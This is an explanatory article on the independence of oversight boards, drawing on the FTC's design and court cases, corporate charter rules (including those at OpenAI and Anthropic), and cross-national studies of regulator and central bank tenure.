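# Do structural rules keep oversight boards independent? Evidence from public agencies, companies and AI labs

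## What insulation rules are and what counts as independence

An oversight board is a small group of people with the power to check somebody else, such as a commission that polices companies, a company's board of directors, or a panel of trustees that guards a charity's purpose. The people who set up such a board usually worry that someone will pressure it, so they often write insulation rules into its statute or charter. These are rules meant to make the board harder to pressure, such as a fixed term or protection from dismissal. Legislatures have relied on them for more than a century, and founders of companies, including some that build artificial intelligence, have adopted them too.

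### The Federal Trade Commission in 1914

Most of the insulation rules that public bodies use appear in one paragraph of American law. *An Act To create a Federal Trade Commission* (1914) set up an agency to stop unfair methods of competition, with five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Act also limited the president's power over the commission in several ways.

Commissioners serve seven-year terms, which are staggered so that seats open in different years. To create this schedule, the first five received terms of three, four, five, six and seven years. Anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, so a resignation does not change the schedule. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted terms long enough for commissioners to become expert, and a membership that could not change completely at one time.

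Staggering terms in this pattern delays a president's takeover of the commission but does not prevent it. When five seven-year terms end in successive years, no terms expire in the other two years of each seven-year cycle. A president who serves a single four-year term will therefore fill between two and four seats through scheduled expirations alone. In four of the seven possible alignments between the presidential term and this cycle, the president fills at least three seats, which is a majority.

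A second rule, known as a party-balance rule, allows no more than three of the five commissioners to belong to the same political party. This limits whom the president can appoint and guarantees that the commission includes someone from outside the majority party, though not that this person will disagree with the majority.

Congress also gave FTC commissioners removal protection, allowing the president to dismiss them for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It did not state that these were the only grounds, and the government later argued that the list was mere guidance. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) and read the listed causes as the only ones, but it struck the protection down as unconstitutional in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and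 the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of agencies with multimember boards have similar or identical removal provisions.

Senator Newlands, who reported the bill, wanted a commission "independent of executive authority, except in its selection". Congress protected commissioners once they were in office but let the president choose them.

Nearly all of these rules protect the commission from the White House, and only one, which bars commissioners from any other business, vocation or employment, protects it from industry. The paragraph that creates the commission doesn't address what shares commissioners may own or where they may work after they leave.

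Congress and later presidents also adjusted the design. The amended text in the U.S. Code, *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, differs from the original in two places. Since 1938, a commissioner whose term has expired has stayed in office until a successor takes over, so the president and Senate can replace that commissioner whenever they agree on someone else. Since 1950, the president has chosen the chair, whom the commissioners originally chose from among themselves. Both amendments gave the president more leverage without changing the three famous rules.

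### Rules inside companies

A company's board of directors is also an overseer. Shareholders elect the board, which hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can fire them. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* stresses that this power belongs to the directors, not the stockholders, and notes that the same section allows staggered boards.

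The exception for charters makes private insulation rules possible. Founders can use the charter to move power away from the people who would ordinarily hold it. They can create a separate share class, meaning stock with its own voting rights, and give it to a body of trustees. They can also reserve board seats that only a named group can fill. They can impose a no-financial-stake rule, which bars trustees from owning shares in the company or otherwise profiting from its success, and they can let sitting trustees choose their own successors, so that no outsider appoints them. Stock exchanges also require listed companies to have independent directors, meaning directors with no employment or material business tie to the company.

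An override clause can undo these protections. It lets others, usually a large majority of shareholders, change or abolish the protected body without its consent. This clause is worth looking for first because people inside a company can amend its charter, and the clause sets how many of them must agree. By contrast, only Congress could rewrite the FTC's statute, and neither the president nor the regulated firms had a vote.

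Some founders go further and change what directors must aim for. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty is easy to meet, because any informed and disinterested decision satisfies it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the stock or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the threshold is about $2 billion.

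The public benefit corporation form legally protects directors who already want to put the mission first. It does little for directors under pressure, because shareholders can still vote them out and only shareholders have legal standing to complain that the company has neglected its purpose. A founder who wants stronger protection has to add insulation rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers that are both public benefit corporations, have added them. OpenAI's rules protect a nonprofit board with a safety committee, and Anthropic's protect the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

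### Independent of whom?

Everything so far concerns formal independence, which is independence on paper. Actual independence is how far a board's decisions are free of the wishes of those it is meant to be independent from. Political scientists often call this "de facto" independence and define it fairly strictly. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, describe political independence as the degree to which an agency makes its daily decisions without interference from politicians and without considering what politicians prefer. Under this definition, a regulator who never hears from the minister but correctly anticipates the minister's wishes and follows them is not independent.

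The phrase "those it is meant to be independent from" can refer to two possible sources of pressure. One is the appointer, meaning the president, chief executive, shareholders or trustees who select the members. The other is the business that the board oversees, and when an overseer comes to serve that business's interests, the result is called capture. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, insist on treating the two relationships separately. They give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent of the government both on paper and in practice. Critics still blamed it for a "light-touch" approach to the banks before the financial crisis of 2008. Poor supervision doesn't prove capture, but the agency's independence from ministers did not determine how it would treat the firms it supervised.

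Gilardi and Maggetti also suggest that dependence on politicians and dependence on industry exclude each other, since an agency cannot serve both, so a regulator controlled by politicians should be fairly free of industry influence. This seems too quick, because a president who sympathises with an industry can appoint regulators who sympathise with it too, and political control then serves the industry. In companies, a chief executive who helps to pick the directors is in effect both their appointer and the person they oversee.

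### Measuring independence on paper

Researchers compare boards by scoring the statutes that govern them. In the best-known method, from *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) asked 21 questions about each agency's legal framework and scored each answer from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). The questions fall into five groups: the agency head, the board members, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and regulatory powers. He averaged the scores within each group, then averaged the five group scores. Across five sectors in seven European countries, the results ranged from 0, where a ministry regulated the sector itself, to 0.75 for the electricity regulators of Belgium and Italy.

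Gilardi did not score American agencies, but his key is easy to apply to the board of the 1914 FTC.

| Gilardi's question about board members | The FTC in 1914 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Seven years | 0.80 |
| Who appoints | President with the Senate | 0.75 |
| Dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| May members hold other government office? | No, if "employment" covers it | 1.00 |
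| Is the appointment renewable? | Yes, without limit | 0.00 |
| Does the law require members to be independent? | No | 0.00 |

The average is 0.54. Staggered terms and the party-balance rule don't affect it because none of the 21 questions covers them. None covers independence from the regulated firms either, and one question can even reward financial dependence on them. An agency scores a full point if its budget comes from outside the government, which may well free it from the finance ministry, but fees levied on the regulated firms are a typical outside source.

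Gilardi called his index's weighting "unavoidably arbitrary", and he built the index to explain why governments delegate power, not to predict how agencies behave. Hanretty and Koop make a more fundamental objection, that earlier indices confuse how much an agency may do with how freely it may do it. For example, Nachmany (2025) observes in *The Original FTC* that the FTC began with a limited set of powers, which it used in aid of Congress and the courts. By 2026 it was enforcing more than 80 statutes. An index that counts powers would show a large gain in independence over a century in which the commissioners' tenure rules hardly changed. Hanretty and Koop also object to treating a law's silence as a sign of weakness, since legislators may leave out a ban on something that nobody would think of doing.

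Their alternative borrows from the marking of exams. Examiners cannot observe a pupil's ability directly, so they infer it from the pattern of answers, and they learn along the way which questions separate strong pupils from weak ones. Hanretty and Koop treated agencies as the pupils and legal provisions as the questions. In simplified form, agency *i*'s underlying response to item *j* is

x\*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + error,

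where θ is the agency's formal independence, α reflects how easily agencies score high on the item, and β captures how sharply the item distinguishes more independent agencies from less independent ones. The higher x\* is, the higher the answer category into which the agency falls. An item with β near zero has nothing to do with whatever the other items have in common.

They sent a survey to 502 organisations worldwide and obtained data on 175 agencies. As a check, they read the statutes of 20 European competition authorities, which agreed well with the survey answers. Four items then failed the test: who appoints the board, who appoints the chief executive, what the agency must report to the legislature, and whether it has sole authority over its sector. The most informative item was the length of board members' terms.

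Term length is informative because it goes together with the other protections in a statute, so a researcher who knows only the term can guess the rest. This does not show whether long terms make officials act more independently. Likewise, the failure of the appointment items does not show that appointments are unimportant, and Hanretty and Koop allow that the method of appointment may still matter for actual independence.

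### Measuring independence in practice

Researchers cannot measure actual independence by reading a statute. Gilardi and Maggetti list separate indicators for pressure from politicians and from regulated firms. The indicators for politicians include the partisanship of nominations, influence over the agency's budget, and how often people move between politics and the agency. Those for regulated firms include how often people move between the industry and the agency, how often the two are in contact, and board members' outside professional activities. Researchers then place each agency on a scale, which requires judgment at every step.

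When Maggetti compared formal and actual independence for 16 West European regulators, formal independence from politicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence, and the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Germany's financial regulator looked more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's looked less so. Hanretty and Koop's revised index correlates slightly better with Maggetti's assessments of actual independence than the older index does (0.34 versus 0.23), though with 16 cases neither correlation is significant. They take the improvement as indirect support for their index. But if researchers prefer an index because it best matches actual independence, it is somewhat circular to then use that match as evidence that formal rules work.

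Other researchers rely on signs that are easier to count, mainly turnover and early departures. If the heads of an agency keep leaving before their terms end, especially after a change of government, somebody is probably pushing them out. But some officials leave early without being forced out. When President Trump named a new FTC chair in January 2025, the outgoing chair, Lina Khan, gave up her seat within weeks, and the Supreme Court described such resignations as customary. A low count can mislead even more, because a member whom nobody dismisses may be secure or may be so obedient that nobody has a reason to dismiss them. A dismissal can even be a sign that a member was independent. President Roosevelt removed the FTC commissioner William Humphrey in 1933 after writing that he did not feel "your mind and my mind go along together".

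Party ties are easy to record but hard to interpret, since a party member can vote against the party and a person with no affiliation can be a loyal friend of the president. Decisions against the appointer's wishes seem to be the most direct evidence of independence because they concern what the board did, but identifying them requires knowing what the appointer wanted, which appointers do not always reveal. Agreement with the appointer is weak evidence that a board lacks independence, because a president who chooses like-minded commissioners will get favorable decisions from people following their own convictions. An appointer who expects the board to refuse may also never press the issue, in which case the board's record will not show its independence.

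## Why the rules might protect a board and why they might fail

### Why a government would give up control

The usual case for an independent board is that a government cannot credibly make some promises by itself. Suppose a government wants private companies to build power stations in a market that a state monopoly used to run. Power stations are expensive and cannot be moved, so the government wants to promise investors prices high enough to repay them. After the stations are built, it has a reason to break that promise, because voters like cheap electricity and the owners will keep the plants running as long as prices cover fuel and wages. Investors can foresee this and refuse to build. The government may do better by handing pricing decisions to a board that it cannot easily control.

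Social scientists call this a credible commitment, and the political scientist Giandomenico Majone did much to apply the idea to European regulators. The government in the power station example limits its own power, but Terry Moe, an American political scientist, stressed the desire to limit what later governments can do. A party in power may lose the next election, and its opponents could then turn the agency against its original purpose. Parties therefore build agencies that their successors will find hard to redirect, even though the same rules limit their own control.

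Gilardi and Maggetti report evidence for both motives. European regulators have more formal independence in utilities, where investors most need reassurance, than in food safety, medicines and the environment. Formal independence also tends to be higher where political uncertainty is high and where few political actors can veto a change of policy. This evidence helps explain why governments adopt the rules, but it does not show whether the rules work. Some governments may not have had a commitment problem. Governments become more likely to create an independent regulator as more of them appear in other countries and sectors, which suggests that some were copying a respected model.

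### How long staggered terms delay an appointer

Staggered terms are the one insulation rule whose effect anyone can calculate in advance. Take a board with *n* seats and terms of *T* years, spaced so that one seat opens every *T/n* years. A new appointer arrives at some point between two openings, so the first seat opens after a wait of between zero and *T/n* years. Each further seat takes another *T/n* years. An appointer who needs *m* seats therefore waits between

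(*m* − 1)*T/n* and *mT/n* years.

On a five-seat board with evenly staggered seven-year terms, a seat opens every 1.4 years, so a new appointer waits 2.8 to 4.2 years to fill three seats. If the appointer is equally likely to take office at any moment, the average wait is 3.5 years, most of a presidential term. The FTC's terms are staggered less evenly, so the wait there ranges from two to five years.

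These figures assume that every sitting member opposes the new appointer, which is unlikely on a board with a party-balance rule. If no party may hold more than three of five seats, a president from the minority party will often inherit two allies and need only one more for a majority. When an opponent's term is the next to end, the wait is between 0 and 1.4 years. When an ally's term ends first, filling that seat doesn't add an ally, so the president has to wait for the next one. If the seats come up in random order, the average wait is 1.4 years instead of 3.5. A party-balance rule therefore shortens the delay that staggered terms create, although the two are usually listed together as protections.

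Early departures shorten it further. If each of three opponents independently has a 15% chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that all three stay is 0.85³, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one leaves is about 39%. Over two years, the chance that at least one leaves is about 62%. Real departures depend on each other and on politics. For example, when a new president demotes a chair, the chair often resigns from the board altogether.

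The calculation also assumes that the appointer cannot dismiss anyone. A president who can dismiss three opponents on the first day doesn't need to wait for their terms to end, and two inherited allies would then be a majority of the members who remain. FTC commissioners have been exposed to such dismissals since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Their terms are still staggered, but this now delays only a president who chooses not to dismiss them.

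Even the full delay of three or four years from staggered terms helps Moe's politicians more than it helps investors. It can protect a policy through most of one hostile presidency. But an investor in a power station that will run for forty years needs a reason to believe that appointers decades from now will also leave the board alone, and staggered terms do not provide one.

### Choosing members who agree

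An appointer who cannot dismiss members at will can still choose people who share their views. Vermeule, in *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013), gives the example of the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between unions and employers. Its members serve fixed terms, and the president may dismiss them for neglect of duty or malfeasance "but for no other cause". Congress originally expected them to be impartial, but Democratic members tend to vote for unions and Republican members for employers, and the board's decisions shift when the presidency passes to the other party.

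Vermeule thinks that presidents achieve this mainly through appointments. As the two parties have moved apart, a nominee's party has become a better guide to how they will vote. The board's subject matter also matters. Unions and employers are on opposite sides of most cases, so both know which nominees they want and have strong reason to lobby for them. The agencies that regulate stock markets and broadcasting deal with a much wider mix of businesses, which cannot always predict which side of a decision they will be on.

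If presidents select board members carefully, removal protection is nearly irrelevant while the president who chose them is in office, because they will seldom disagree. It matters a great deal after an election if the new president disagrees about almost everything with a member whom the last president chose for loyalty. Removal protection should therefore have most of its effect just after the White House changes parties. Moe's account suggests the same, since it holds that the purpose of the protection was to restrain the next government.

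### Conventions that protect boards without a statute

Vermeule argues more broadly that removal protection is neither sufficient nor necessary for independence in practice. The labor board is his evidence that it is not sufficient. As evidence that it is not necessary, he cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Election Commission, whose statutes set fixed terms but do not limit the grounds for dismissal. A fixed term does not by itself protect an American official, because the Supreme Court held in 1897 that the president could dismiss an officeholder before a four-year term ended. The chair of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, has removal protection as a board member but no express protection as chair. Lawyers and politicians nevertheless treated all these officials as independent. Vermeule called it "unimaginable" that President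 Obama would fire Ben Bernanke, the chair at the time, without serious cause.

He argues that conventions protect these officials. He defines a convention as a regular pattern of political behavior that people follow because they feel obliged to. Presidents pardon a turkey every Thanksgiving, but that regularity alone doesn't make it a convention, since no one would retaliate against a president who stopped. The sense of obligation may be moral, or it may come from fear of the consequences. A president may leave the other party's appointees in place because that party will one day be able to return the favor or retaliate.

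Game theorists study this kind of restraint with repeated games. In a simple version, a party keeps to the convention as long as

*g* ≤ *L* × δ/(1 − δ),

where *g* is what the party gains now by breaking the convention, *L* is what it loses in every later period once the other side retaliates, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before. If δ is 0.8, the party holds back unless the immediate gain is more than four times the loss per period. If δ is 0.5, it breaks the convention as soon as the gain exceeds the loss. Restraint is therefore weakest in a president who cares little about what happens after leaving office, or who doubts that the other party will retaliate.

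Conventions can also end abruptly. For more than a century, presidents followed Thomas Jefferson's practice of addressing Congress only in writing, until Woodrow Wilson ended it by giving a speech there.

President Trump also tested the conventions of agency independence in 2025. Within days of taking office, he demanded the resignations of three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, then fired two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Jones, Lindley and Smith, *Testing the Independence Hypothesis*, 2025). Neither body's statute protects members from removal, and convention did not keep the members in office. But he also fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, whose statute does provide that protection. She sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement before the case moved to higher courts. The written rule did not deter the president,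 but it gave her a strong legal claim.

The Federal Reserve fared better. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a separate, narrow ruling that the Court issued on the day it ruled against the FTC commissioner. The Court found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve director argue her case before firing her. Statutes protected both officials from dismissal without cause, so having a written rule cannot explain the different results. The central bank's long-standing reputation for independence may have helped, as Vermeule would expect, but the disputes also differed because the president claimed to have cause for firing the director.

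### Doubts about the power to dismiss

Some scholars doubt that the power to dismiss officials gives presidents much control. If they are right, protecting board members from dismissal achieves little. *Removal as a Political Question* (Huq, 2013) bases this argument on presidents' limited information. Officials often understand the conditions their agency faces better than the president does. The president also cannot observe their effort directly, and results depend partly on circumstances that nobody at the agency controls.

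A president who judges officials' obedience by results can be badly misled, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials follow instructions 80% of the time. Results disappoint the president 30% of the time when they follow instructions and 70% of the time when they don't. After a disappointing result, the chance that the officials disobeyed is 0.14/0.38, or about 37%. A president who fired people after every bad result would mostly be firing people who had followed instructions.

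Ganesh Sitaraman, another legal scholar, argues that removing officials may be unnecessary or ineffective, or may even reduce political control. Jones and colleagues explain that the political consequences may prevent most dismissals even where the law allows them, and that presidents have other ways to influence an agency. A dismissal could also backfire by leaving a post empty for months while the Senate considers a successor.

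Huq's argument applies better to the daily work of a large agency than to the votes of a board. When a commissioner votes against suing a company, the president can read the vote in the public record and doesn't have to infer it. The rarity of dismissals also doesn't show that the power to dismiss is useless, because a single dismissal may make the remaining members more cautious without any further dismissals.

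### Pressure from the regulated business

In *Insulating Agencies*, Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, asked how well the classic rules protect agencies from capture. Those rules are a multimember board, limits on dismissal and exemption from White House review of regulations, according to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. All three mainly restrict the president. Even if officials serve seven-year terms, a company that wants a lenient regulator can still lobby the legislators who control the agency's budget, supply technical information that the agency cannot get elsewhere, challenge unwelcome rules in court, and offer jobs to officials when they leave.

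The danger is greatest when only one side is organized. A crib safety standard may cost a few manufacturers a great deal while giving each of several million families a small benefit, so the manufacturers follow every step of the process and most families never hear of it. In labor disputes, by contrast, both unions and employers can afford lobbyists. Barkow still sees some value in the classic rules, because companies also ask presidents to restrain agencies, and a board that can resist the president is protected from that pressure. But she argues that the rules leave companies other ways to influence the board.

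She proposes rules aimed at those other routes. An agency could send its budget request straight to Congress or have its own source of income. The law could require its leaders to have relevant expertise and bar them from working for regulated companies for a time after they leave. State officials could enforce the same law, so a company would have to win over many enforcers instead of one. The agency could also publish research to alert voters to what is at stake, and public advocates could have a formal role within it.

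The details of such rules can undermine them. Barkow describes two federal banking agencies that collected fees from the institutions they supervised, so they did not rely on Congress for money. But those institutions could switch regulators and take their fees with them, which made the agencies financially dependent on the industry. The agencies competed to attract institutions by overriding state consumer-protection laws.

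Barkow compares two agencies to support her case. The Consumer Product Safety Commission relied on the classic rules, and the Jotwell review calls it notoriously ineffective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has several of the additional features, but Congress had only just created it when she wrote, so it had no record to compare. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, treated the law that created the bureau as a chance to test such theories. That test became harder to interpret in 2020, when the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of the bureau's single director. A president who sympathized with lenders could then replace the director at will, whatever other safeguards the bureau had.

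Nicholas Bagley, another law professor, objected in *Agency Hygiene* (2010) that Barkow's designs may help a new agency but leave largely open what to do about one that industry has already captured. Congress could redesign such an agency, but that might take a very long time. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, instead proposes limiting what boards can decide, through more specific statutes, stronger disclosure requirements and rules that no one can change for a set period. This could reduce both kinds of pressure, because neither a president nor a company gains much by influencing a board that has little discretion. However, the board would also have less freedom to respond when circumstances change.

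### When a chief executive bargains over the board

In 1998 the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach published a model of how a chief executive can gain influence over the choice of directors even if the board starts out independent.

In the model, nobody knows at first how able the chief executive is. The directors see the company's early results, revise their estimate, and then bargain with the chief executive over pay and over who will fill seats on the board. The new board decides how closely to investigate the chief executive's ability, and more independent directors investigate more. If they find bad news, they may hire a replacement. The chief executive wants to keep the job and so prefers directors who will investigate less.

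Good results give the chief executive leverage. The directors now believe that any replacement would probably be worse, so they will concede something to keep the person they have, and board seats are one thing they can concede. They also have less to gain from investigating. A simplified calculation shows how much less. Let μ be the directors' estimate of how much better the chief executive is than a replacement, and let *s* be the typical amount by which an investigation would change that estimate. If the possible changes follow a normal distribution and μ is zero or higher, the expected benefit of investigating is

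*V* = *s*φ(μ/*s*) − μΦ(−μ/*s*),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below it. If *s* is 1, the benefit is 0.40 for a chief executive who seems no better than a replacement, 0.08 for one who seems one unit better and 0.01 for one who seems two units better. Once a chief executive looks impressive, an investigation is very unlikely to change the directors' minds, so giving up some scrutiny seems cheap.

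Each concession can therefore make sense for shareholders at the time. It becomes a problem if results later worsen and the directors who joined in the good years are still on the board. Stock exchange rules on independent directors do not prevent this, because a chief executive's friend can qualify if they have no job at the company and no business tie to it. Researchers call directors who joined after the chief executive took office "co-opted", whether or not they are friends. Staggered terms slow the build-up of co-opted directors but cannot stop it, because every seat comes up within one full term and a chief executive, unlike a president, has no fixed date for leaving.

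### What each argument predicts

Researchers can test these arguments, but one result may fit several of them. If nothing changes after a court strikes down a board's removal protection, conventions may still be protecting its members, or the president may already have chosen loyal ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that removal protection is redundant while both parties want an agency insulated, and begins to matter when the agency's leaders and the president are on opposite sides.

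| Argument | What researchers should observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent boards make promises credible | Investment rises, and policies survive changes of government, where boards have more formal independence | Investors and later governments behave the same whatever the statute contains |
| Staggered terms delay control | Decisions move toward a new appointer gradually, as seats change hands | Decisions move at once, before any seat changes hands |
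| Removal protection keeps members independent | After a court ends the protection, members leave early or side with the president more often, especially those whom the other party appointed | Departures and votes stay the same, even among the other party's appointees |
| Appointers get their way through selection | Members vote with the party that chose them, whether or not they have removal protection | Protected members drift away from the party that chose them |
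| Conventions matter more than statutes | Boards without removal protection are as secure as boards with it, until a president breaks the convention at little political cost | Boards with protection are consistently more secure than equally respected boards without it |
| The power to dismiss gives little control | Presidents who gain the power get no more cooperation from boards | Cooperation increases, even if the president fires nobody |
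| The classic rules do little against capture | Long terms and removal protection make little difference to how a board treats industry, while rules on funding and later employment do | Boards with only the classic rules are clearly tougher on industry |
| Successful chief executives gain influence over their boards | Boards become less independent after good results and over a chief executive's tenure, and add independent directors after bad results | Changes in board membership have no connection with results or tenure |

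## Comparisons of regulators, central banks and courts across countries

Researchers who test these arguments across countries mostly study the heads of agencies, not whole boards. Newspapers and annual reports record when a chief executive takes office and leaves, but there is no similar record of decisions that changed after a minister intervened privately. Most of the results below therefore concern who gets and keeps a job, and only indirectly what that person decides.

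### How long the heads of regulators last

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in Western Europe, which regulate fields from energy to food safety. They took two measures from earlier research on central banks. An agency's vulnerability is the share of changes of government after which it had a new chief executive within six months. Its turnover is one divided by the average tenure in years. If chief executives last five years on average, turnover is 0.2, and if two of eight new governments soon had a new chief executive to deal with, vulnerability is 0.25. They then calculated

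actual independence = 1 − (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2,

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the number of standard deviations by which the agency's vulnerability and turnover exceed the average.

Agencies with more formal independence scored higher, and the link was statistically significant. Agencies were also more independent in countries with a stronger rule of law and more veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose consent a government needs to act. For example, a minister who must persuade two coalition partners before replacing a regulator may leave the regulator in place even if the statute allows removal.

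Part of the link between formal independence and low turnover could be mechanical, since a statute that gives the chief executive a long term will reduce turnover even if no minister wants to interfere. Hanretty and Koop reply that few of the items in their index of formal independence concern the appointment or dismissal of chief executives, and that many chief executives left before their terms ended. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it, because five of the 22 items affect how long a chief executive may stay.

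Hanretty and Koop checked whether long tenures simply reflected obedience by looking at the 26 people in their data who had served for 12 years or more. Eighteen had worked at agencies where no change of government had brought a new chief executive, which Hanretty and Koop took as a sign that these people were not subservient. But someone who obeyed each new government in turn would have the same record. The biographies of the other eight are better evidence. Valfrid Paulsson, for example, who headed Sweden's environmental regulator, had the longest tenure in the sample. He successfully opposed a Social Democratic government's plan to dam a river and later served under two conservative governments.

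In the cases described, outright dismissals were rare. Most political departures happened because a government declined to reappoint someone whose term had ended. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he had quarreled with ministers over his tough line on former state-owned utilities. Protection against removal doesn't help a regulator whose term has ended. A regulator who wants a second term has a reason to please ministers throughout the first, which is why indices of formal independence score non-renewable terms higher.

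In a later paper, *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Hanretty and Koop (2017) compared competition authorities in 30 mostly rich countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. This is some evidence in favor of insulation rules, although an agency can do careful work and still avoid cases that would embarrass a minister.

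### The smaller study that found almost no link

Martino Maggetti's comparison of formal and actual independence at only 16 regulators seems to contradict this. Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Some regulators, such as Sweden's competition authority, are more independent in practice than their statutes would suggest, while others, such as the Dutch telecoms regulator, have strong statutes but little independence in practice.

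These claims about individual agencies are compatible with a real average effect, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The average effect in Maggetti's data is also very uncertain. Gilardi and Maggetti report that each additional point of formal independence was associated with 0.37 points of actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 1.29, which includes both zero and a one-for-one increase in actual independence. Sixteen agencies are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, so the larger study is the better guide to the average.

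Maggetti found that formal independence helped to explain actual independence only when the agency had also existed for a long time and the political system had many veto players. Yet governments tend to write stronger protections where there are fewer veto players. Gilardi and Maggetti explain that veto players and independent agencies both make policy hard to reverse, so countries with few veto players need an independent agency more. If Maggetti is right, those are also the countries where the written rules have the least effect on their own.

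### Protection for people with the wrong party ties

The cases that matter most are those in which a government faces an official from the other side, and average turnover doesn't isolate them. To study these cases, Ennser-Jedenastik, in *Credibility vs. Control*, collected the résumés of about 300 chief executives who led 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries between 2000 and 2013. He coded each person's party ties from past offices, candidacies, jobs with politicians and party membership. About a third had such ties. He compared how quickly executives tied to governing parties, those tied to opposition parties and those with no ties lost their jobs, excluding departures for reasons such as illness, term limits or promotion.

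Ties to a governing party did not clearly affect a chief executive's risk of losing the job, but ties to an opposition party raised it. In agencies with average formal independence, chief executives with opposition ties were 3.8 times as likely to lose the job one year after appointment as those without party ties. The ratio fell to 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three, and the difference had disappeared by the fifth year. In agencies that scored above 49 on a 100-point scale of formal independence, opposition ties did not clearly raise the risk even in the first year.

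This fits the expectation that removal protection matters most when officials and the government are on opposite sides. Ennser-Jedenastik found the same penalty whether an official's party was already in opposition when they were appointed or lost power later.

However, these estimates are based on few people. Only 32 of the chief executives had opposition ties when they were appointed, and the estimated penalty in the third year is based on just 15. Simpler models also give weaker results than the figures above. Without controls, chief executives with opposition ties had a 54% higher risk of removal, but that difference largely vanished once he accounted for the rule of law, the agency's formal independence and other factors. It returned only when he let the effect of opposition ties vary with both formal independence and time in office. There are good reasons to expect such variation, but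 a model this flexible can find patterns in a small group that would not appear in another sample.

For roughly the first three years in office, chief executives of more independent agencies were more likely to lose their jobs than those of less independent agencies, and they were clearly safer only after six and a half years. This pattern is hard to explain. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that powerful independent agencies attract more scrutiny when a new chief executive arrives, but he could not test this with his data.

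Governments can also overrule a regulator without removing anyone. In December 2006 Portugal's energy regulator proposed to let electricity tariffs rise by as much as 16%, but the government limited the increase to 6% by decree. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest. Two weeks later the government replaced him with an economist who had served as a state secretary in earlier cabinets of the same party. A count of early departures, used as a measure of political interference, would include this case only because Vasconcelos resigned. If he had stayed, the count would not have reflected the decree, which was the more important interference.

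### Strong rules and friendly appointments

A government that expects little control over an official after the appointment has more reason to choose a political ally. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, tested this with a larger group that included deputy chief executives and board members as well as chief executives. He identified 786 people appointed to top posts between 1996 and 2013 and recorded whether each had ties to a party then in government.

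In the fifth of the sample with the least formal independence, 14% of appointees had such ties, compared with 35% in the fifth with the most. With controls for the agency's size and age, the type of post, the rule of law and other differences between countries, the predicted chance of a post going to a government ally rose from 3% at the bottom of the formal independence scale to between 26% and 28% at the top. An increase of 21 points in formal independence, or one standard deviation, nearly doubled the odds. The odds were also almost three times as high for chief executives as for other top posts, as one would expect if governments care most about the posts with the most influence.

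His earlier data, which covered only chief executives, showed no clear pattern of this kind. Government allies made up 20% of chief executives at agencies with low formal independence, 29% at those with medium independence and 23% at those with high independence. The later analysis deserves more weight because these were raw percentages from a smaller sample, but the link may be weaker for chief executives than the later averages suggest.

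The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. A government can appoint its allies to a well-protected agency, and if it then loses an election, the same protection keeps them in office under its opponents. The rules therefore work as intended for the politicians Terry Moe described, who want to bind the next government, but they may make matters worse for citizens who hoped for regulators with no party loyalties. Whether they do depends on how the appointees behave, and Ennser-Jedenastik did not examine their decisions.

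### Central bank governors

Economists studied the gap between law and practice at central banks before political scientists studied it at other regulators. Central banks set interest rates, and politicians facing an election often want lower rates than central bankers think wise. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries over four decades. Because the law might not describe practice, they also measured how often countries replaced their central bank governors and used a questionnaire answered by specialists in 23 countries.

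Turkey shows why it is necessary to measure both legal independence and the turnover of governors. Its central bank is independent by law, yet during President Erdoğan's dispute with it over interest rates, one governor lasted 16 months and his successor less than five. Turnover can reveal political pressure in a case like this, but it can miss that pressure where governors keep their jobs by doing what the government wants.

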